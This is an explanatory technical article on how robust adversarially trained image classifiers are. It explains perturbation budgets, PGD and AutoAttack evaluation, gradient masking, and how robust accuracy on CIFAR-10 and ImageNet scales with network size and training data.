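# Robustness of larger adversarially trained image classifiers to bigger perturbation budgets and stronger attacks

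## What do perturbation budget, attack strength and model size mean for an image classifier?

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers fit the weights on labelled pictures and then measure clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test pictures that the network labels correctly. Even when clean accuracy is high, an attacker who knows the weights can compute a change, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists face recognition, malware detection and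 vision for autonomous cars as uses where such pictures are a security problem.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that are attacked anew at each training step. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for small networks, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) extended it to ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 networks and found that the adversarially trained ones were the most robust. The largest adversarially trained ImageNet networks had about 200 million parameters until Wang, Li and colleagues trained one with a billion in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

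### The perturbation budget

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change each colour value in an image. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 values in all. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the range. For example, a brown pixel with red 142, green 97 and blue 60 could be changed to have red anywhere from 134 to 150, green from 89 to 105 and blue from 52 to 68. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually divides colour values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

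If δ is the list of all the changes, the limit applies to the largest of them in either direction:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

This measure of size is the l-infinity norm, and ε is the budget. The literature also uses the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l1 norm, which is the sum of their absolute values. Both let an attacker concentrate a large change on a few pixels, which is impossible under a small l-infinity budget. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly as numbers. Moving every value of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 4/255 gives a change with an l2 norm of about 6, three times the l2 budget of 2 that Wang and colleagues used on ImageNet.

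The usual l-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took these values for their public leaderboard of robust classifiers from earlier work, where the aim was a budget small enough to leave an image's true label unchanged. At 8/255 this holds only approximately. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images after an attack on their most robust network, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly one in ten. The study was small, but it suggests that at budgets well above 8/255 a person would also lose some of the accuracy that a network loses.

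### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is a picture and f is the network. The maximisation is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and finds the allowed change to the picture that raises the loss most. The minimisation is the training, which keeps the attacked pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. A training program alternates between the two, batch by batch. Some recipes, including the one Bartoldson and colleagues followed, use a variant of this loss called TRADES to balance accuracy on clean pictures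 against accuracy on attacked ones.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change within the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The program first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows for every colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. Then it projects, which for the l-infinity norm means clipping any change that has gone over the budget. For the brown pixel, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2 (both in units of 1/255), an update might go like this:

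| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 142 | 97 | 60 |
| Change before the update | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + |
| Change after the step | +9 | −5 | +2 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | +2 |
| New value | 150 | 92 | 62 |

The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because this norm limits each colour value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. It needs small steps because the gradient changes as the picture changes. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the whole budget in one step, so it relies on a gradient that may be wrong by the end of that step.

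Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ten attack steps of 2/255. These total 20/255, slightly more than a pixel value needs to cross its whole allowed range of 16/255. They estimate that each such training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, which partly explains why adversarially trained networks stayed small for so long.

### Datasets and networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet used in robustness tests, has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures. Networks usually receive ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values. Because strong attacks are slow, Wang and colleagues followed the RobustBench convention of running them on 5,000 of the validation pictures. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error for 5,000 pictures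 is about 0.7 percentage points, so a half-point difference between two ImageNet networks deserves little weight.

Large networks often train on far more than these sets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, and Wang and colleagues used DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. So when a small network is compared with a large one, the large one has often also trained on much more data.

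Most of the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from wide residual networks. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes the sum on. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found in *Wide Residual Networks* that giving the layers more channels, or parallel filters, improved accuracy more efficiently than adding layers. WRN-70-16 has 70 convolutional layers and is 16 times as wide as the original design. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, so tripling the width from WRN-28-4 to WRN-28-12 raises the count from 6 million to 53 million.

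The largest networks used on ImageNet are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as if each patch were a word. An operation called attention lets each patch use information from every other patch. In the name ViT-H/14, "H" stands for the model size, "Huge", and 14 means that each patch is 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes 256 patches. With 16-pixel patches it becomes 196, which reduces the computation but barely changes the number of parameters.

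Two other families fall between these designs. *Swin Transformer* (2021) restricts attention to local windows and shifts the windows so that information can pass between them. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) built ConvNeXt in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by adding transformer design choices, other than attention, to a residual network one at a time. Model sizes in both families are labelled T (tiny), S (small), B (base) and L (large), and ConvNeXt also has XL (extra large).

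| Family | Parameters, in millions |
|---|---|
| Wide residual network | WRN-28-4: 6; WRN-28-10: 36.5; WRN-70-16: 267; WRN-82-16: 316 |
| Swin | T: 28; B: 88; L: 197 |
| ConvNeXt | T: 29; B: 89; L: 198; XL: 350 |
| Vision transformer | B/16: 86; L/16: 307; H/14: 632; g/14: 1,013 |

The figure for ViT-g/14 comes from the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024). Its table also lists ViT-H/14 at 304 million parameters, which is about the size of ViT-L and less than half the count in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' paper.

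Model size in this sense is different from compute. ConvNeXt-L has 198 million parameters at any image resolution, but it uses about 34 billion arithmetic operations for a 224-pixel image and 101 billion for a 384-pixel one. Image resolution is therefore another thing to hold fixed when measuring the effect of model size.

### Two ways for a test to be harder than training

A tester can raise the test budget above the training budget, for instance by attacking at 12/255 a network trained at 8/255. The set of allowed pictures then grows to include pictures altered more than any used in training. Alternatively, the tester can stay at 8/255 and search better, with more gradient steps, several random starts or a different kind of attack. The set of allowed pictures and the network's weaknesses then stay the same, but the tester finds more of those weaknesses.

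Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and, separately, against attack strength, which they counted in iterations or in queries to the network. The order of two defences could reverse along either curve. The attack-strength curve also shows how long a network resists an attack, which a final score does not. For example, one network may fall to zero accuracy after 10 iterations and another only after 100, though an attacker with enough time breaks both.

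Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) argued in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* for plotting accuracy over all perturbation budgets instead of picking one, and a later dispute illustrates why. One group of researchers reported that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and another reported no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, traced the conflict to the different budgets the two groups had used. Similarly, a claim that large networks are more robust than small ones may not hold at other budgets if it rests on tests at only one.

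### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. Researchers instead measure the share of images still labeled correctly after a particular attack. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a change that would work. The measured accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true one, and a better attack can only bring it closer. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter the label, but for networks not trained for certification this bound is often far below the true accuracy.

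Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and the gap between them varies widely. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, found that the final losses were similar, and conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not do much better. This has held up fairly well for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy under 40 steps of PGD is about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. But Croce and colleagues tested a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Running one of AutoAttack's four components with 30 random starts instead of the standard one reduced it to 7.4%.

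Attack strength affects comparisons between model sizes. If a large network scores three points higher than a small one under PGD, it may have fewer weaknesses, or PGD may be worse at finding them. Running a stronger attack on both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Retention

Accuracy above the training budget needs a separate measure because the more robust network starts with higher accuracy and can lose more of it. This measure, retention, is the robust accuracy at a test budget above the training budget, divided by the robust accuracy at the training budget. The two networks in this table are invented, and both were trained at 8/255.

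| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 60% | 75% |
| Robust accuracy at 16/255 | 30% | 42% |
| Points lost | 30 | 33 |
| Retention | 50% | 56% |

The larger network loses more points but has higher retention. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a picture that withstands all attacks at the larger budget also withstands them at the smaller one. Retention is therefore the share of pictures secure at 8/255 that remain secure at 16/255, which is half for the smaller network and 56% for the larger.

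High retention alone doesn't show that a classifier is robust. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right 10% of the time at any budget, so its retention is 100%. Retention also depends on the attacks used to measure it. If a tester runs AutoAttack at 8/255 but only a short PGD attack at 16/255, the accuracy measured at 16/255 is a looser upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the retention comes out too high.

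## Why does AutoAttack break images that PGD leaves correctly classified?

Many papers report a network's robust accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack at the same budget, and the AutoAttack figure is almost always lower. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, because researchers often tested new defences with badly tuned attacks. They ran it on 49 published networks and got a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 points lower in 13 cases. In the exception, the original test had used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of it. Recent work such as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses AutoAttack's four attacks.

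### The four attacks

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. PGD usually changes the image to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability.

AutoAttack's first component, APGD-CE (Auto-PGD on cross-entropy), raises the same loss as PGD but sets its own step size. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, enough to move a colour value across its whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, APGD-CE checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint. After halving, it restarts from the best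 image found so far. The large early steps search the allowed set widely, and the small later ones refine the best image. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous move (momentum).

The second component uses the same step-size rule with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and targets one wrong class at a time. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unmodified image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

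The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than raising a loss within a fixed budget. It does this using a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and a target class. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes, with 100 iterations each.

AutoAttack's last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes a square patch of the image at random, queries the network, and keeps the change if the network's scores move towards an error. AutoAttack runs it for up to 5,000 queries per image.

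An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four attacks. The attacks can therefore run in sequence, dropping each image once one of them breaks it, and their order affects only the running time. An image that survives has gone through 1,000 steps of APGD, 900 iterations of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack, compared with 20 steps for a single run of PGD-20. This table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's tests. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the first two networks and 0.031, which is almost the same, for the others.

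| Network | APGD-CE | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, standard adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| WRN-28-10, adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| ResNet-18 with a different defence | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| DenseNet-121 with a discontinuous output | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

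Accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than under its strongest single attack because its component attacks break partly different images. The difference is small for the two adversarially trained networks, where the targeted DLR attack alone gives nearly the full result. AutoAttack needs varied attacks because some of them fail on particular networks. Of the other two networks, APGD-CE broke almost nothing on the ResNet-18, whose clean accuracy was 81.30%, and FAB broke nothing on the DenseNet-121, where only Square, which doesn't use gradients, came close to the full AutoAttack result.

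### The DLR loss

Write z_y for the logit of the correct class, r for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on for all the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the highest incorrect logit minus the correct one. Used alone, it is an older loss called the margin loss, or CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. Dividing it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits makes the result independent of scale. Suppose the logits for a picture of a dog are dog 6, cat 4 and deer 1, with all others lower. The DLR loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change any predicted label, and it leaves the DLR loss at −0.4, but it changes the margin loss from −2 to −20.

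The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and turns positive when it is wrong. Dividing by the lead over the second class instead of the third would give −1 for every correctly classified picture, and an attack can't climb a constant. For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

Averaging the third and fourth logits also keeps the loss from becoming constant, as it would with the untargeted denominator if the target were the third class.

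### Step size, steps and restarts

PGD with a fixed step size stops making progress early. When Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, the loss plateaued after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. APGD reached a higher loss for every number of iterations. A plateau in the loss therefore doesn't mean that an attack has found the worst-case image. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, took a plateau as evidence that 20 steps were enough for a small network on clothing images, but PGD may have been stuck there too.

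No fixed step size suits every network. Croce and Hein compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with 100 iterations and five restarts. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46% respectively. On a defence that distorts the loss, the largest step was by far the most effective, lowering accuracy to 62.52%, against 71.42% for ε/4, because steps that large act more like a random search. Averaged over 43 networks, automatic step sizes lowered accuracy under cross-entropy modestly, from 54.84% for the best fixed setting to 54.00%.

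Restarts matter even less for ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, one run of APGD-CE left 44.75% of images correctly classified, and five runs left 44.56%.

### Competing wrong classes

Most of the gap on these networks comes from PGD's loss. Untargeted cross-entropy pushes towards all wrong classes at once, each weighted by its probability, and these pushes can cancel. Suppose the dog logit leads cat and horse by 5 each, and an attacker can raise or lower each of two colour values by one step without affecting the dog logit. Raising the first value adds 3 to the cat logit and takes 4 from the horse logit. Raising the second adds 4 to cat and takes 3 from horse. Starting from the original image, cross-entropy weights cat and horse equally, so PGD lowers the first value and raises the second, which adds only 1 to each logit. An attack that targets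 cat raises both values, which adds 7 to the cat logit and changes the prediction.

| Attack | First value | Second value | Cat logit | Horse logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | down | up | −3 + 4 = +1 | +4 − 3 = +1 |
| Aimed at horse | down | down | −3 − 4 = −7 | +4 + 3 = +7 |

PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, which can split the attack between several wrong classes. Suppose a model correctly labels an image "dog" and considers cat and horse equally probable. PGD then moves each pixel value towards whichever of the two classes gains more from the change. If this raises both classes' scores by 1, the label stays "dog". AutoAttack also includes attacks that target one class at a time, and aiming at horse alone could raise its score by 7, enough to change the label.

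Croce and Hein measured the effect of targeting by running the DLR attack with and without targets. Targets reduced accuracy from 46.03% to 44.28% on the network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 32.0% to 27.7% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255. The comparison isn't quite fair because the targeted attack used nine runs and the untargeted one five. But extra restarts lower accuracy so little on such networks that they probably explain only a small part of the difference.

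A loss can also mislead an attack when there is only one wrong class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with a single input and two classes, where the attacker may move the input by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers both logits, and the classifier stays correct all the way to +2. Moving left raises both, but the wrong class's logit overtakes the correct one, so the attack would succeed at −2. The margin loss combines the slopes of the two logits at the starting point, where the correct logit's slope is steeper, so the attack moves right and fails.

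"Imbalanced Gradients: A Subtle Cause of Overestimated Adversarial Robustness" reports that PGD can fail when one term of the margin loss (the strongest wrong logit minus the correct logit) has a much larger gradient than the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction. It names label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence, as a major cause. On four defences, a 20-step PGD attack that only raised the strongest wrong logit broke more images than one using the full margin loss, but the full margin loss was better on a network with standard adversarial training.

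### Saturated gradients

Cross-entropy has a further weakness, which involves the size of the logits. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\, g_i - (1-p_y)\, g_y$$

where p_i is the probability of class i and g_i is the gradient of its logit. With the dog logits above, the factor 1 − p_y is about 0.12. When every logit is ten times as large, the lead over cat is 20 instead of 2, and the factor is about e^−20, or 2 in a billion. The weight on the cat logit shrinks equally.

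Rounding causes the problem. The small factor alone would do no harm, because PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient. In single precision, the usual number format, values just below 1 lie about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. The term for the correct logit becomes zero, and the attack has no information about how to lower that logit. The cat term stays nonzero until the lead reaches roughly 100, where its probability rounds to zero too, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD does not move. In half precision, a shorter format, both terms are zero at a lead of 20.

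Croce and Hein showed this effect on the ResNet-18 in the table above. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, and the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

Saturation probably matters little for networks with ordinary adversarial training. These networks train on attacked images and misclassify many of them. A wrong answer with a lead of 20 produces a loss of about 20, so training discourages leads that large. Label smoothing limits them further. Bartoldson and colleagues used a smoothing of 0.1, which on CIFAR-10 sets the target probability to 91% for the correct label and 1% for each of the others. With these targets, the loss is lowest at a lead of ln 91, or about 4.5, where the factor 1 − p_y is 0.09.

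Croce and Hein's measurements also suggest that saturation is uncommon, though none measures logits directly. If saturation were common, the margin loss would clearly beat cross-entropy. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks that did best under AutoAttack at 8/255, APGD was stronger with cross-entropy on five and with the margin loss on the other five, never by more than 1.7 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy was about one point stronger. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), however, prefers the margin loss as the stronger attack, on the grounds that it concentrates on the two most likely classes.

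### What "PGD" stands for

AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, but PGD is a family of attacks, and papers choose different members of it.

| Paper | PGD attack used for testing |
|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 steps of ε/4, on cross-entropy and on the margin loss |
| Durgule | 20 steps of ε/4 on cross-entropy, worst of three random starts |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 steps of 1/255 from a random start, at a budget of 4/255 |
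| Bartoldson and colleagues | 40 steps on the margin loss |
| Croce and Hein | 100 steps with five restarts, for three step sizes and three losses |

The loss that PGD maximizes can determine the size of the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, one ResNet-32 trained with an alternative to cross-entropy had 56.04% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy and 44.41% under PGD on the margin loss, with the same number and size of steps. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.48%, so the gap was 12.6 points with cross-entropy and 0.9 with the margin loss. The one-point gap that Bartoldson and colleagues report comes from an attack on the margin loss. A larger gap in a paper that attacked cross-entropy may reflect the attack rather than the network, so gaps are comparable only when they come from the same PGD attack.

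PGD remains useful because it takes little compute. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a common practice of running plain PGD after every training epoch to decide when to stop, and AutoAttack on the finished network.

### Two ways of stating the gap

The gap in percentage points is the accuracy under PGD minus the accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\mathrm{PGD}} - A_{\mathrm{AA}}$$

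Dividing it by the accuracy under PGD gives the share of PGD survivors that AutoAttack breaks:

$$\text{share} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{PGD}} - A_{\mathrm{AA}}}{A_{\mathrm{PGD}}}$$

The second formula assumes that AutoAttack breaks every image that PGD breaks. This is nearly true, but PGD may break a few images that AutoAttack doesn't, which would make the true share slightly higher.

In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet results at 4/255, Swin-B classified 60.2% of images correctly under 100-step PGD and 57.3% under AutoAttack, while ResNet-152 classified 49.6% and 46.7% correctly. The gap is 2.9 points for both models, but as a share of the images that survived PGD, it is 4.8% for Swin-B and 5.8% for ResNet-152, because fewer images survived PGD on ResNet-152. The test used 1,000 images, so 2.9 points is 29 images, and chance could easily move that number by five.

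The gap in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack differs most from the share of PGD survivors that AutoAttack breaks when accuracy is near zero. One defence in Croce and Hein's tests kept 1.90% accuracy under PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack, a gap of 1.6 points, but AutoAttack broke 86% of the images that survived PGD. Readers can use the gap to judge how much to subtract from a published PGD score, and the share to judge how far to trust a single image that PGD failed to break. Because larger networks usually start from a higher accuracy, comparisons across model sizes need both measures.

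### Masked gradients

A network has masked gradients when the gradient an attacker computes does not lead to changes that would fool the network, although such changes exist. The usual forms, according to Ma and colleagues, are functions without a usable derivative, randomness inside the network, and gradients that vanish or explode. Saturated cross-entropy, for example, makes gradients vanish. Such a network looks robust under PGD, but an attack that uses a different loss or no gradients breaks it.

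Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 with a single PGD attack, using 100 steps of size ε/4 with momentum, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy under PGD was higher than under AutoAttack by 0.8 to 4.6 points for 16 of the networks, 9 to 13 points for three, and 24 to 86 points for the remaining six. Because these groups are clearly separated, a gap of a few points looks like the normal result of PGD's weaker search, and one above 20 almost certainly means that PGD failed. In the 86-point case, robust accuracy was 85.7% under PGD and zero under AutoAttack.

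New defences still have this problem. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) tests a defence that hides parts of the input and, without adversarial training, strongly resists standard gradient attacks. But an EfficientNet-B0 with this defence kept 0.20% accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss.

Some checks for masked gradients do not need AutoAttack. At a budget of 255/255 an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests networks that read marks on voting ballots, found that one network kept 16% accuracy at that budget under an iterative attack on cross-entropy, and attributed this to masked gradients. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of small quantum-inspired networks, also requires that a gradient-free attack not reach a higher loss than PGD, and that PGD beat a random change.

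A one-step attack should not lower accuracy more than a long one. In Liu and colleagues' results, however, the transformer XCiT-L kept 55.7% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method and 57.1% under 100 steps of PGD. A misprint is more likely than gradient masking, because the two smaller XCiT networks show the normal order and XCiT-L kept 49.6% under AutoAttack. The 7.5-point gap between XCiT-L's PGD and AutoAttack accuracies is still misleading.

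A small gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is weaker evidence than a large one, because it can mean either that PGD was already strong, as with the margin loss on the ResNet-32, or that both attacks fail on the same images. Three of AutoAttack's four components follow gradients, and the fourth has a limited number of queries. The DenseNet-121 in the table is the defence mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell well below AutoAttack's 18.5% once one component had more random starts. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses hidden by imbalanced gradients. Ma and colleagues report that an ensemble built to exploit such gradients beat AutoAttack on most of the 17 defences they examined. On ImageNet, AutoAttack runs targeted attacks on only 9 of an image's 999 wrong classes. Accuracy after AutoAttack is therefore still an upper bound on robust accuracy, however close the PGD figure is.

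## How much robust accuracy does a larger network gain on CIFAR-10?

On CIFAR-10, doubling a network's parameters with the same training recipe and images adds roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Published gains are often larger, usually because the larger network also trained on more or better images.

### Early experiments

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured the effect of network size on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network, by factors from 0.5 to 2, and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. Among adversarially trained networks this ratio rose with size, and for one-step attacks it came close to 1 at double width. Among networks trained without adversarial examples, a middle size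 had the highest ratio.

These networks were trained only on one-step attacks, which gave them almost no protection against iterative ones. At a budget of 16/255, one iterative attack reduced the standard-sized network's accuracy to 1.5%. Larger networks usually did better against iterative attacks too, but no network's ratio came near 1.

Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they began with a tiny network of two convolutional layers and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the task from clean pictures, but under PGD training they learned to give the same answer for every picture. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked pictures kept falling. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around the data points, which takes a more complicated boundary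 than separating the points alone.

In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", Madry et al. made a residual network ten times as wide for CIFAR-10. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD-20, and they expected still larger networks to do better.

### The objection to width

Width can also make a network less stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, point out that a network is robust on a picture only if it labels the picture correctly and no allowed change alters that label. Perturbation stability is their term for the share of pictures whose label no allowed change can alter, whether or not that label is correct. If a narrow network labels 78 of 100 pictures correctly and 52 of those are stable, while a wide network labels 85 correctly and 51 of those are stable, the wide network has higher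 clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy.

Wu, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 34-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Stability fell with every increase in width, and the network of width 5 had slightly higher robust accuracy than the one of width 10. They blame a setting in the training loss, which for one picture has the form

$$L(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[ L(x+\delta) - L(x) \big]$$

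The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The bracket is the extra loss that an attack can cause, and λ sets its weight. TRADES replaces the bracket with a measure of how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities. Because tuning λ takes a lot of compute, developers often choose it on a small network and reuse it on a wide one. Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that a wide network needs a larger λ, and report that raising it restores the benefit of width.

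They bound the bracket from above by ε times the steepest slope of the loss within the budget. Using results on very wide networks, they argue that this slope grows with width if λ stays the same. Stability need not fall when this upper bound rises, so the measurements are better evidence.

How much the objection matters probably depends on the amount of training data. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, some of them with a million extra synthetic images. Without the synthetic images, robust accuracy varied widely with the choice of loss and with weight averaging, which smooths the weights during training. These choices mattered less, and model size mattered more, for networks trained with the synthetic images.

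A later experiment also suggests that λ matters little when data is plentiful. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained an 85-million-parameter transformer on 50 million synthetic images with λ set to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%. They varied λ at only one network size, so a much larger network might still need a different value.

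### Same recipe, larger network

Wu, Song and colleagues also collected published results, including three pairs of networks that differ in size but not in data, batch size or training length. Pang and colleagues (2022) and Gowal and colleagues (2021) each trained WRN-28-10 (36 million parameters) and WRN-70-16 (267 million). Wu, Song and colleagues trained the third pair, the vision transformers ViT-B/2 (85 million) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), both with 2-pixel patches. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent at 8/255.

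| Pair | Synthetic images | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1 million | 61.51 | 63.74 | 2.23 | 0.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 63.38 | 66.11 | 2.73 | 0.9 |
| Vision transformers | 50 million | 71.31 | 72.17 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about half a point. Testing both networks on the same images cancels part of this error, but the gain for the transformers is still only slightly larger than chance could produce.

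Training data affected these scores more than network size did. The large network in the Pang pair, a WRN-70-16, trained on a million images and scored 63.74%. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on 50 million images from a better generator, for five times as long, and reached 70.69%, then a record. Their WRN-28-10 scored 67.31% but trained on only 20 million images, so the 3.4-point gap between the two networks can't be attributed to size alone.

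### A law for size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and training data separately. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and repeated this with seven image sources of different quality. Each network saw nearly every image only once, so a longer run meant more new images. All their tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the results don't predict accuracy at larger budgets.

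They then fitted a formula to the loss on test pictures attacked with 40 steps of PGD:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The terms containing N and D shrink as those numbers grow, and E' is a floor that increasing N or D cannot lower. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Because the exponents are so small, doubling N or D shrinks the corresponding term by only 15%.

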